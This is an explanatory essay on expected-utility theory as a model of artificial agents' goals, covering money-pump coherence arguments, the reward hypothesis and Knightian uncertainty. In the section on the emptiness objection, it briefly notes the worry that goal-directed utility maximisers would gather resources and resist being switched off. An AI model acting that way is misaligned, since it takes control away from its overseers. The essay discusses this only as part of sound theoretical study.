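# Expected-utility maximisation as a model of artificial agents' goals in uncertain, changing environments

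## What does it mean to say that an agent maximises expected utility?

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the act with the highest total. Daniel Bernoulli had the main idea in 1738. He argued that a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000 ducats may be worth 9,000 ducats to a rich man but not to a pauper, so a sensible buyer averages what the money is worth to him rather than the amounts of money. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its axioms, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended it to choices where the agent is not given the probabilities.

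Economists use expected-utility theory to model consumers and investors. Researchers in artificial intelligence adopted it as a model of the agents they want to build. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) quotes two of them describing such an agent as a "synthetic homo economicus". On this model, an artificial agent's goal is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent pursues its goal by maximising the expected value of that function. Whether this is a good model of an agent in an uncertain and changing world is disputed, and much of the dispute is about where the probabilities used to calculate the expected value come from.

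### The parts of the model

Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel across town. A short road beside a river takes 10 minutes when the road is dry and 60 when it is flooded. A long road over the hill always takes 25. Taking the short road and taking the long road are the robot's *acts*. "Dry" and "flooded" are the *states*, features of the world that affect the result of the robot's choice but that it does not control. The travel times are the *outcomes*.

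| | Dry | Flooded |
|---|---|---|
| Short road | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Long road | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |

The table looks innocent, but it already assumes a good deal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out the framework, exactly one of the listed states obtains, the agent performs exactly one of the listed acts, and no state rules out any act. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

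EU(a) = sum over s of P(s) · U(outcome of a in s),

where P(s) is the probability of state s and U is the utility function. Let each minute of travel cost one unit of utility, and let p be the probability of a flood. The short road has expected utility −(10 + 50p), because its expected time is 10(1 − p) + 60p. The long road has −25. The two are equal at p = 0.3, so the robot takes the short road when p is below 0.3 and the long road when it is above. (The formula also assumes that the choice of road is no evidence about the river and has no effect on it. Where acts and states are connected, decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use.)

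The threshold of 0.3 depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, as well as on the order of the outcomes. If the best outcome, 10 minutes, has utility 1 and the worst, 60 minutes, has utility 0, then the short road has expected utility 1 − p. If every minute counts equally, 25 minutes has utility 0.7 and the threshold is still 0.3, because changing the zero point and unit of the scale doesn't affect the choice. But a customer who mainly wants to avoid an hour's wait might give 25 minutes a utility of 0.9. The robot should then take the short road only when p is below 0.1, even though the order of the outcomes is the same.

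The robot also needs a value for p, and it should revise that value as evidence comes in. The probability it holds before some piece of evidence is its *prior*, and the probability it holds afterwards is its *posterior*. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(flood | alarm) = P(alarm | flood) · P(flood) / P(alarm).

Suppose the prior probability of a flood is 0.2, and a sensor by the river sounds an alarm on 80% of flooded mornings and 10% of dry ones. The alarm sounds with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24, and the posterior probability of a flood after an alarm is 0.16/0.24, or two thirds, so the robot goes over the hill. If the sensor stays silent, the probability drops to about 0.05 and the robot takes the river road. Without the sensor, the robot's best plan is to take the river road every morning, which averages 20 minutes. The sensor lowers the average to 15.6. I. J. Good proved in 1967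 that, in general, an agent that updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it decides.

### What the representation theorems prove

We have not yet said where the utilities come from. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived them from preferences among lotteries, which are prospects with given probabilities. Suppose the customer can choose between a sure 25 minutes and a lottery that gives either 10 minutes or 60. We raise the chance of 10 minutes until she no longer cares which option she gets. If that happens at a chance of 0.7, her utility for 25 minutes is 0.7, on a scale where 60 minutes has utility 0 and 10 minutes has utility 1.

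This procedure works only if the agent's preferences are consistent in the ways the theorem specifies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four axioms, and three of them are completeness, transitivity and continuity. *Completeness* means that, of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. *Transitivity* means that an agent that ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, ranks C at least as high as A. *Continuity* means that if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. People often balk at continuity when A is death and C is ten dollars, though the same people will accept a small risk of death by crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

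*Independence*, the remaining axiom, requires that a preference between two prospects survive when the agent mixes the same third prospect, with the same probability, into both. The French economist Maurice Allais found a case where many people break it. Offered $2,400 for certain, or a hundred-ticket lottery in which one ticket pays nothing, 33 pay $2,500 and 66 pay $2,400, they take the certain sum. Now change the $2,400 on those 66 tickets to nothing, in both options. Many switch to the gamble with the $2,500 prize. The change was the same on both sides, so independence forbids the switch, and no utility function over sums of money can reproduce it. (Naudé's summary of the theorem lists only the other three axioms, which are not enough.)

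Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

Savage's theorem applies even when the robot is not given probabilities, because it derives them, as well as utilities, from preferences. Its acts assign outcomes to states, as in the rows of the table, and its axioms again include a complete and transitive ordering. A counterpart of independence, the *sure-thing principle*, requires the agent to ignore any state in which the two acts being compared have the same outcome. Further axioms require that the ranking of outcomes not depend on which state is actual, and that the size of a prize not affect which event the agent would rather bet on. The agent must also prefer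 some outcome to another, and it must be possible to divide the states into events as improbable as one likes. From preferences that satisfy these axioms, Savage derived a unique probability function and a utility function which together represent the agent as maximising expected utility. He inferred beliefs from preferences between bets. If an agent would rather win a prize on a flood than win the same prize on a coin landing heads, it thinks a flood more likely.

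Savage's theory requires the agent to have preferences over a very large set of acts, one for every possible assignment of outcomes to states. One of these acts yields "ten minutes on a dry road" when the road is flooded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an internal tension in the theory, since outcomes must be described in enough detail to include whatever matters to the agent, but adding detail makes more of these combinations nonsensical. Savage confined the theory to "small worlds", where the agent can survey the possibilities beforehand. His axioms also don't tie the probabilities to the facts. A robot can satisfy all of them while putting the chance of a flood at one in a hundred in a town where the river floods every other morning.

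Both theorems establish that an agent *can be represented* as a maximiser, but neither implies that the agent calculates anything. The calculation is infeasible in general. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a robot with opinions about just 50 logically independent propositions. Without further assumptions, its designers would have to store a probability and a utility for each of 2^50 combinations, which is more than two quadrillion numbers. But the principle of maximising expected utility specifies only which acts to choose, so an agent can satisfy it without doing the calculation. A delivery robot with one hard-wired rule, "hill road if the alarm sounds, river road otherwise", has no utilities stored in it, yet on the figures above it maximises expected utility every morning. Attributing a utility function to a system in this sense therefore describes a pattern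 in its choices and leaves open whether anything inside the system corresponds to the function.

### The same form in artificial intelligence

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error, the agent receives a number called the *reward* at each step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later ones discounted. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does after each possible history, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return. If the delivery robot receives a reward of −1 per minute, without discounting, "always take the short road" has an expected return of −20, "always take the long road" has −25, and "obey the alarm" has −15.6.

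*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), a mathematical theory of an ideal agent, matches the expected-utility formula exactly. Hutter values a policy by multiplying the probability of each environment the agent might be in by the total reward the policy would collect there, then adding up the results. Environments correspond to states, policies to acts, and total reward to utility. If the true probabilities are known, the formula defines the best policy, and finding it requires only computing power. Since they are usually unknown, Hutter replaces them with a universal prior that covers every computable environment. The resulting agent, AIXI, is uncomputable, and Hutter offers it as a definition of the problem that AI has to solve.

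Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, conjectured that we can think of every goal and purpose as the maximisation of expected cumulative reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what this *reward hypothesis* requires. If the reward may depend on the agent's whole history, the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms suffice. In practice, designers want a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, which requires a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, adding the same step t to the front of two different histories must shrink the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t) that doesn't depend on the histories. The utility of a history h with t in front of it then equals r(t) + γ(t)·u(h), which gives the familiar discounted sum of rewards.

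The extra axiom can exclude goals with deadlines. Suppose the parcel is worth 1 if it arrives within 30 minutes and nothing if it arrives later. Trips of 20 and 29 minutes are then equally good, but if the robot makes a five-minute stop before each, the 20-minute trip is still in time and the 29-minute trip is late. No discount factor can make equal values unequal in this way, so a reward of the simple kind can't represent this goal unless the robot's observations include a clock.

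Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that a designer who writes down such a reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, whether or not they suit it. Completeness, for example, rules out values that cannot be compared. By contrast, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) credits expected utility theory with separating the specification of a reward from the mechanics of the environment, so that a designer can set a reward of minus one per minute without knowing anything about rivers.

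### Three uses of the model

People use the model for different purposes, and an argument against one use may not apply to the others. An observer may use it to describe or predict behaviour, for example to predict that the robot will take the river road whenever its estimate of p is below 0.3. A critic may use it as a standard of rational choice and say that a robot that takes the river road at p = 0.5 is making a mistake by its own standards. An engineer may use it to design an agent, by writing down a reward and searching for the policy with the highest expected return.

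Economists and psychologists have long known that the expected-utility model mispredicts human choices in many situations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this does not settle whether people *should* choose as it prescribes. An engineer can also accept expected utility as the standard for good choices without designing an agent to calculate it. If working out the best act takes an hour, a cruder rule that works in a second may achieve higher expected utility. Even an agent designed to maximise expected utility may not behave as the model describes, since a search for policies with a high expected return in training can produce one that behaves quite differently on roads it did not encounter there.

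The descriptive use has its own weakness, because an observer with enough freedom in describing the outcomes can make almost any behaviour fit expected-utility maximisation. The people in Allais's example count as maximisers if "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for sure" is a worse outcome than plain "nothing". An observer can use a utility function to predict behaviour only by limiting what counts as an outcome before observing the behaviour.

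### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

So far, the agent has had a probability for every state. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot. The second kind, where no well-founded probability is available, is now called Knightian uncertainty. The robot faces risk in a town that has recorded floods for fifty years and whose river has not changed, but it faces Knightian uncertainty in a town with no records, where someone upstream opens a sluice for reasons the robot doesn't know.

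*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a simple case in which an agent repeatedly pulls one of two levers. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Before each pull, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism picks new probabilities within these ranges. A long record of payouts doesn't help the agent, because the mechanism may make the first lever look attractive and then lower its probability once the agent switches to it. The agent knows only the ranges. It can still use them to choose a lever, for instance the second, which has the better worst case, but it has no good reason to favour one probability within a range over another.

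Milton Friedman rejected the distinction, arguing that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Savage's theorem seems to support him, since an agent with coherent preferences has a probability for every event, whether or not it has records to base them on. But many people's preferences are not coherent in Savage's sense. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 100 red balls and 200 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on green, and would also rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". The first preference requires red to be more probable than green and the second requires the reverse, so no assignment of probabilities fits both. A follower of Savage can call this a mistake, but others see it as a sensible response to not knowing the odds.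 Even if an agent can always produce a probability, that does not show that the probability is worth acting on.

The main objection to modelling goals as utility functions is that an agent cannot assign probabilities to states it cannot list, and its prior over the states it can list may be little better than a guess. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that the formalism of reinforcement learning excludes Knightian uncertainty from the start, and that an agent in an open world will meet situations that neither it nor its designers foresaw. The robot's table, for example, has no column for a landslide or for a by-law that bans robots from the river road. Defenders of the model reply that a poor prior does little lasting harm because data correct it, so robots that start with different estimates of the flood risk will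 come to agree after enough mornings by the same river. They also argue that no agent, including any organism, can cope with a future that bears no relation to the past. Lehman and colleagues point to the zebra mussel, which crossed from Europe in ships' ballast tanks and overran the Great Lakes, waters its ancestors had never met. A defender can answer that lakes differ little in the respects that matter to a mussel.

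## Why would a capable artificial agent be expected to maximise expected utility?

The usual answer is that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will, in some situation, give up something it wants and get nothing in return. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave this *coherence argument* in 2007, in work on machines that can rewrite their own programs. He reasoned that such a machine would find and repair the flaws in its preferences that waste its resources, and would end up as an expected-utility maximiser. The best-known later statement is *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an Arbital essay by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The philosopher Adam Bales has since set the argument out in premises to test each one.

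1. If an agent's preferences break any of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence, continuity), someone can lead it through a series of trades to a sure loss.
2. Advanced AI systems will not be open to such losses.
3. So their preferences will satisfy all four axioms, and they will behave as if they maximised expected utility.
4. Knowing this helps us predict what they will do.

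Bales adds the last premise because a true but useless model of AI would be of little interest. He rejects premises 1, 2 and 4, though he thinks a weaker argument still holds.

### How a money pump works

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay a cent to act on any of these preferences. If it starts with A, a trader can offer it C for A and a cent, then B for C and a cent, and finally A for B and a cent. The agent accepts each trade and ends up with A again, three cents poorer. It would have done better, by its own standards, to refuse every trade. The loss doesn't require a trader. In Omohundro's example, a person who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose wastes a lot of time on taxi rides.

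An agent that knows the whole series of trades in advance can escape this simple pump. It can see that if it swapped C for B, it would then accept the last trade and end up with A, which it likes less than C, so it stops at C. Because it prefers C, even after paying a cent, to the A it started with, it has lost nothing by its own standards. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, which defends each of the axioms in this way, Gustafsson (2022) therefore looks for pumps that work on agents who know every offer in advance.

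An agent whose preferences contain no cycles can rank its options, but a utility function also needs quantities. Yudkowsky derives these from rates of exchange. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. Her trades don't fit any fixed rate between apples and oranges, because she bought oranges for four apples each and sold them for two and three. An agent that avoids such losses trades everything it values at consistent rates, and we can then express all the rates in one unit, which we call utility.

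Similar reasoning applies to beliefs. An agent that gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails a probability of 0.7 will trade an apple for a gamble that pays 0.8 of an apple whether the coin lands heads or tails, because it values the gamble at 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. Arguments showing that inconsistent probabilities can lead to a sure loss are called Dutch book arguments.

For independence, Yudkowsky uses a variant of Allais's case. An agent prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first choice with a coin toss in front of it: on heads the agent gets nothing, and on tails it gets whichever of the first two options a switch selects. The switch is set to the certain million. Before the toss, the agent pays a cent to move it to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, the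 agent pays another cent to move it back, and if the coin lands heads, the agent has paid a cent for nothing. Either way it would have done better to leave the switch alone. (Here too, an agent that foresaw its change of mind would keep the first cent.)

Arbital presents these cases as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and refers the reader to the statistician Abraham Wald for the theorem itself. Wald's *complete class theorem* compares policies for an agent that doesn't know the state of the world. One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every state and better in some. According to the theorem, the undominated policies are exactly those that maximise expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the states. The hill road takes the delivery robot 25 minutes whether or not the river floods, so it dominates the same route with a pointless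 five-minute stop. Without the stop, neither of the two roads dominates the other, and each is best for some probability of a flood.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) denies that any theorem shows that an agent that avoids dominated choices must maximise expected utility. Wald's theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't mention losses, and Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. In the discussion below the essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah gave a short proof that if an agent can't be money-pumped, there is no cycle of options in which it would pay to swap each for the next. He also thought it unfair to expect an English summary of a theorem to list every assumption. But he and Thornley agreed that completeness has to be assumed.

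### Agents with incomplete preferences

An agent that has to take one of two options can do so without preferring it or being indifferent, so having to choose doesn't guarantee that the agent's preferences are complete. Such an agent has a *preferential gap* between the options, which Thornley distinguishes from indifference by improving one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still be undecided when a dollar is added to the egg. No utility function can represent this gap, because if the egg and the album had equal utility, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg, and if their utilities differed, she would already prefer one of them.

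The pump against such an agent uses A−, a slightly worse version of A. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a gap between A and B and another between B and A−. It starts with A and may swap it for B, since it does not prefer A. It may then swap B for A−, since it does not prefer B, which would leave it with something it likes less than A.

It *may* do this, but its preferences don't require it to. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule and has given up A for B will refuse A− and keep B. The rule blocks every pump of this kind, and Thornley shows that, on certain assumptions, following it never means acting against a preference. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule could force it to act against a preference only if it excluded B for being worse than A, and C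 were worse than B. By transitivity, C would then be worse than A too, and an agent that foresaw having only options worse than A would not have turned A down.

The proof needs strict preferences to be transitive and the agent to know its future offers and reason backwards from them. Critics object that real agents seldom have such foresight. Thornley answers that if an agent loses out through ignorance, its preferences aren't at fault. This is a fair answer to the money pump, which assumes the same foresight, but an agent in an unfamiliar world may still turn A down and then find that only worse things are on offer. Gustafsson has a chapter against *resolute choice*, which means sticking to a plan that one would now prefer to abandon. Thornley's agent doesn't need to be resolute, since its rule only settles choices that its preferences leave open. However, its choices do depend on its past.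 An agent that holds B and is offered A− must refuse if it once gave up A, but otherwise may accept.

John Wentworth, another AI researcher, found the same dependence on the past in financial markets. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he recounts how he concluded that the world's markets have no utility function. Nobody can exploit a market of utility-maximising traders, but its implied preferences are incomplete because they depend on how it reached its current state. He proposed modelling an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of *subagents*, each with its own utility function and a veto over trades.

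Wentworth later came to think that such committees would tend to make their preferences complete. Suppose a robot's committee has one member that values speed and one that values battery life. A coin toss will decide whether the robot is offered a faster motor, worth +3 to the speed member and −1 to the battery member, or a more efficient one, worth −1 to the speed member and +3 to the battery member. If each member can veto, the committee will refuse either motor. But if both members agree before the toss to accept whichever motor is offered, each has an expected gain of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. A committee that makes this agreement chooses motors as though it were maximising the sum of the two utilities.

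A committee that refuses both motors never suffers a sure loss, since one member is better off for the refusal whichever way the coin lands, so Thornley's point stands. But the committee misses a gain that both members wanted beforehand, and a capable agent has some reason to look for such gains. Its ability to take them depends on whether its members can bind themselves and agree on the odds.

### Would a capable agent remove its inconsistencies?

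Bales thinks premise 1 fails even if there is a good money pump for completeness, because there isn't one for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than accept any chance of C, however small, to get A. Such an agent will pay a cent to remove a 10% risk of C, and will pay the same to remove a risk of 1% or one in a billion. Each payment lowers its risk, so it never suffers a sure loss, though paying may look foolish. An AI that assigned infinite badness to the suffering of infinitely many people would behave like this, and Bales sees no guarantee that developers would train this behaviour out. One can keep continuity as a simplifying assumption or use a weaker theory without it, but neither choice is justified by the threat of exploitation.

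The case for premise 2 is that developers will put enormous effort into making AI systems competent, and that being exploitable is a kind of incompetence. Bales points out that company boards are under heavy competitive pressure too, and many vote by majority. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then the board has cyclic preferences even though none of its members does. Competition has not got rid of such boards, perhaps because few people are in a position to exploit them or because voting has advantages that make up for being exploitable.

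To exploit an agent's inconsistent preferences, someone has to know what they are and have the right goods to trade. Even then, they may find it easier to use fraud, threats or better information, which work just as well on an agent with consistent preferences. Exact expected-utility maximisation over a detailed model of the world also takes too much computation, and developers could put the effort of making an agent consistent into making it better at something else.

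Bales adds a third drawback, which arises when an AI with the cyclic preferences above designs its own successor. To make the successor consistent, the AI has to drop or reverse one of its preferences, say the one for C over A. If it reverses this preference, the successor will spend resources to get A instead of C, which the original AI considers worse.

Bales still thinks that training and competition will push AI systems towards expected-utility maximisation, most strongly in situations that they meet often and in which someone is likely to exploit them. A system might then come close to the model in its dealings with people and depart from it elsewhere. This is believable, but much weaker than the original argument. It doesn't extend to situations that the system has rarely or never met, which are where an observer would most want a prediction.

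### The emptiness objection

Shah argues that even if an AI satisfies all four axioms, we learn almost nothing about it from that, and Bales rejects premise 4 for the same reason. For any system, we can define a utility function over histories that gives 1 to every history in which the system does exactly what it would in fact do, and 0 to all the others. The system maximises this function, whatever it does. A robot that only twitches maximises such a function. So does the victim of the money pump, since the function can rank first the history in which the victim has A, then C, then B, then A again.

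Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's reasoning as two premises, that all behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. A system can therefore maximise some utility function without being goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, which the twitching robot does not do. The distinction matters because the standard worries about utility maximisers, such as that they will gather resources and resist being switched off, concern goal-directed systems. Shah thinks people probably will build such systems, because of what they want from AI and how they train it rather than because of any theorem.

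One could try to block the trick by defining utility only over states of the world at a given moment. The money pump's victim would then be making a mistake again, because it pays three cents to return to the same state. But many ordinary goals are about how things happen as well as how they end. A customer may want her parcel delivered without the robot breaking the speed limit, and the parcel's presence on her doorstep doesn't show how fast the robot drove. Utility over whole histories can capture such goals, but it is so permissive that it rules out no behaviour.

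Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, replies that Shah has refuted a claim that Yudkowsky didn't make. She reads the coherence argument as saying only that *if* an agent is goal-directed, then expected-utility maximisation is the right mathematical model. In her view, goal-directed agents deserve the attention because they are the main source of danger, and perhaps also the best defence against it. But she grants that the conclusion remains empty unless we restrict the utility function. She also says that the kind of learning agent she favours doesn't look much like an expected-utility maximiser, and takes this as a sign that the von Neumann-Morgenstern assumptions are the wrong place to start. Her reading saves the argument from Shah's objection, but someone now has to show on other grounds that AI systems will have goals.

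The obvious restriction is to count only simple utility functions. "Lose one unit for every minute of travel" is short and lets us predict what the robot will do on roads it has never seen. A description of the function in Shah's construction is as long as the record of the robot's behaviour and gives no predictions beyond it. Bales suggests that AI systems may well have fairly simple utility functions, because these are easier to compute with or because successful learners tend to favour simplicity.

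Requiring the utility function to be simple is not quite enough to exclude the twitching robot, because "one unit for twitching now, and nothing for later" is simple and fits its behaviour. "One unit for every twitch" does not fit, because an agent with that goal would protect its power supply so that it could keep twitching. To exclude the robot, we must also require the function to be about the results of actions and not the actions themselves, which is close to assuming that the agent has goals in the ordinary sense.

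Training may supply this missing assumption. If developers grade a delivery robot on how quickly parcels arrive, a robot that drives in circles will score poorly, and training will remove the habit even though some utility function would have rewarded it. Grace makes a broadly similar argument against Shah, that a force pushes AI systems towards goal-directed behaviour. However, this argument depends on how training works, so its conclusion holds only for situations the training covered. For example, a robot trained on roads without roundabouts might still circle one indefinitely.

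### The reward hypothesis

Training could also produce an agent that maximises expected utility, without any appeal to exploitation. If Sutton's reward hypothesis is right, an engineer can express any goal as a reward and train a system to maximise it. This argument also avoids much of the emptiness objection, because the engineer chooses the utility function before the system acts, and an observer can't adjust it afterwards to fit the system's behaviour.

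The hypothesis holds only for goals that satisfy the five axioms of Bowling and colleagues. We can restate the fifth, the one about discounting, as a comparison of lotteries. Let A and B be two possible futures, let t be a single step that might come before either of them, and let the discount factor for that step be one half. Compare two lotteries:

- a two-thirds chance of t followed by A, and a one-third chance of B alone;
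- a two-thirds chance of t followed by B, and a one-third chance of A alone.

The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between them. Equivalently, putting t first must halve the difference in utility between A and B.

No money-pump argument supports the fifth axiom. If the robot has no clock, the preferences of a customer with a 30-minute deadline violate the axiom, even though she has a utility function over whole trips and nobody can exploit her. Engineers like the axiom because it lets a system learn from one step at a time. That is a good reason to use it, but rationality doesn't require it.

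The axioms also apply to the preferences of whoever sets the goal, not to the trained system, which may have learned some other rule that happened to score well in training. The reward hypothesis is therefore a better argument for using expected return as a design target than for predicting that the trained system will maximise it.

### What the arguments take as given

Both routes start from a list of possibilities. A money pump works only if the agent can already compare the options a trader offers. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem starts with lotteries whose odds are known. Savage's theorem does not require known odds, but like Wald's, it needs a list of states. The reward hypothesis concerns a ranking of lotteries over histories, which consist of observations and actions from a fixed set, and a policy's expected return is defined only given probabilities for how the environment will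 respond.

Coherence requires these probabilities to be consistent with one another, but not to be accurate. If the robot puts the chance of a flood at one in a hundred when the river floods every other morning, and never revises this figure, it takes the river road every day and averages 35 minutes, when the hill road would take 25. By Wald's theorem, its policy is still undominated, because the river road saves 15 minutes on a dry morning. Someone who knew how often the river floods could win money from the robot by betting on floods, but no single bet would be a sure win, so this is not a money pump.

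Money-pump arguments are even less help when a possibility is missing from the robot's list of states. If the robot has never conceived of a landslide, a trader can't offer it a bet on one without first explaining what a landslide is. Once the robot understands, it has to make its preferences consistent over a new list that includes landslides. It can do so whether it gives a landslide a probability of one in ten or one in ten million, so avoiding money pumps gives it no reason to choose one over the other.

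## What if the agent cannot list the situations it may face?

In Savage's best-known example of a decision, a cook making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. *Savage's Omelet* (Jeffrey, 1977) quotes the three acts that Savage allows: break the egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Since the egg is either good or rotten, the whole problem fits in a table with six cells.

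| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, a good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

The cook can go through every cell before touching the egg, so this is one of the small worlds to which Savage confined his theory. He summed up his approach to such problems with the proverb "Look before you leap", and contrasted it with another, "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". His son, Sam Savage (2020), quotes him in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* as finding "some truth in both of them". Taken to the limit, looking before leaping means making a single decision in one's life, about how to live, with a plan for every situation that might come up. Savage thought no one was able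 even "to plan a picnic or to play a game of chess" this way.

An agent may be unable to list every situation it could face because there are too many, or because it has never thought of some of them. In chess, the rules determine every possible game, so a full list exists in principle but is too long to go through, and more computing power helps. Nobody has a list of everything that can happen at a picnic, and more computing power doesn't help an agent consider something it has never thought of.

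Savage hoped to form small worlds from the large one by ignoring distinctions. His state "rotten" covers every way the rest of the world might be while the egg is rotten. This is harmless if the ignored distinctions don't affect the choice, but the agent would have to examine the large world to check that. Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, quotes Savage's admission that his solution was unsatisfactory because one couldn't verify it without "taking the grand world much too seriously".

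Some problems are fully defined from the start. *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds?* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012) describes a manufacturer who wants to pack 12 ounces of soup in as little tin as possible. Geometry gives the best design, so the manufacturer can safely say that no other design uses less tin. The designer of an aircraft's flight control system can't say that a design is the best possible, because the conditions the aircraft will meet are too complex and uncertain.

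### What a missing state does to the formula

Our robot's table has columns only for "dry" and "flooded" mornings. Suppose the town closes the river road to delivery robots. The next morning is dry, so the robot expects a 10-minute trip. A warden turns it back halfway, and it has to go home and then over the hill, which makes the trip 35 minutes in all. The entry "10 minutes" was correct only for dry mornings when the road was open to robots, a condition nobody had written down because nobody had thought of it.

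The expected-utility formula needs a probability and a utility for each state. The robot had neither for "dry, but closed to robots", so it could not have used the formula to anticipate that state.

Leaving closures out of the table is worse than thinking them unlikely. Suppose another robot's table includes closures and gives them a chance of one in a thousand. On its way to the river, it passes a "no robots" sign. The sign is up on 90% of mornings when the road is closed and, as a prank, on one in ten thousand mornings when it is open. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a closure rises from 0.001 to about 0.9, and the robot turns round. Our robot passes the same sign but has no probability to raise, because it has not conceived of a closure, a condition called *unawareness*.

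### Does consistency still matter in a large world?

The economist Ken Binmore, in *Making decisions in large worlds*, complains that Savage's successors dropped his restriction to small worlds. Savage thought it "ridiculous" and "preposterous" to treat every world as small. On Binmore's reading, the second half of Savage's book develops a different set of ideas for large worlds, though those who know of it usually consider it a failure.

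Binmore asks why anyone should want consistent beliefs, given that Savage's axioms don't make beliefs accurate. Physicists know that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other where they overlap, but they keep both because each predicts well in its own domain. They would like a single consistent theory, but not one that predicts less well.

In a small world, consistency has some authority because of how the agent reaches it. As Binmore reconstructs Savage's view, the agent first imagines each body of evidence it might receive and asks itself what it would then believe. The answers will probably conflict, so it adjusts them until a single prior yields them all by Bayes' rule. The prior just summarises the result. (Savage revised his own choices in this way when Allais pointed out that they were inconsistent.) However, a robot that has never thought of a by-law can't ask itself what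 it would believe after seeing the sign. It can still pick a prior and update it consistently for ever, but it hasn't done the work that gives consistency its authority.

Binmore compares applying expected-utility theory to an agent that cannot list the situations it may face with applying Euclid's geometry to the globe. In a field, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees as exactly as anyone can measure. On a triangle drawn across a large part of the globe, they add up to more. Euclid's axioms are still consistent, but they don't accurately describe a triangle that large.

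A follower of Savage can reply that inconsistent beliefs still expose an agent to a sure loss. Binmore can accept this and still argue that consistency is one virtue among several, so an agent surprised by something it never considered may do better to rethink its beliefs than to stick to the updates it had planned. He doesn't object to using a prior that has worked well in similar problems. For gambles on newly discovered events, he proposes his own rule, one of several for agents that lack a reliable prior.

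Sam Savage argues that small models are useful in practice. We can learn something true about airliners from a paper aeroplane, and people who can't handle the simplest models of chance are unlikely to do better without any. He also recalls that when he learned to fly gliders, he couldn't control the aircraft until his instructor made him stop staring at the instruments and look out of the windscreen. He would want people to use both models and direct observation. This is a good case for using the robot's table as an aid to judgement, but a robot that acts directly on its table has nothing outside the table to check it against.

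### Are AI systems confined to small worlds?

Naudé argues that AI systems can work only in small worlds, where every possible situation can be listed in advance, because they are built on expected utility theory and the theory applies only there. His examples, from March 2023, were chatbots and search engines. He says AI still can't deal with unforeseen situations as they arise, as humans can. He infers that worries about aligning AI with human values may become somewhat less urgent, and that those that remain might be better described as safety issues.

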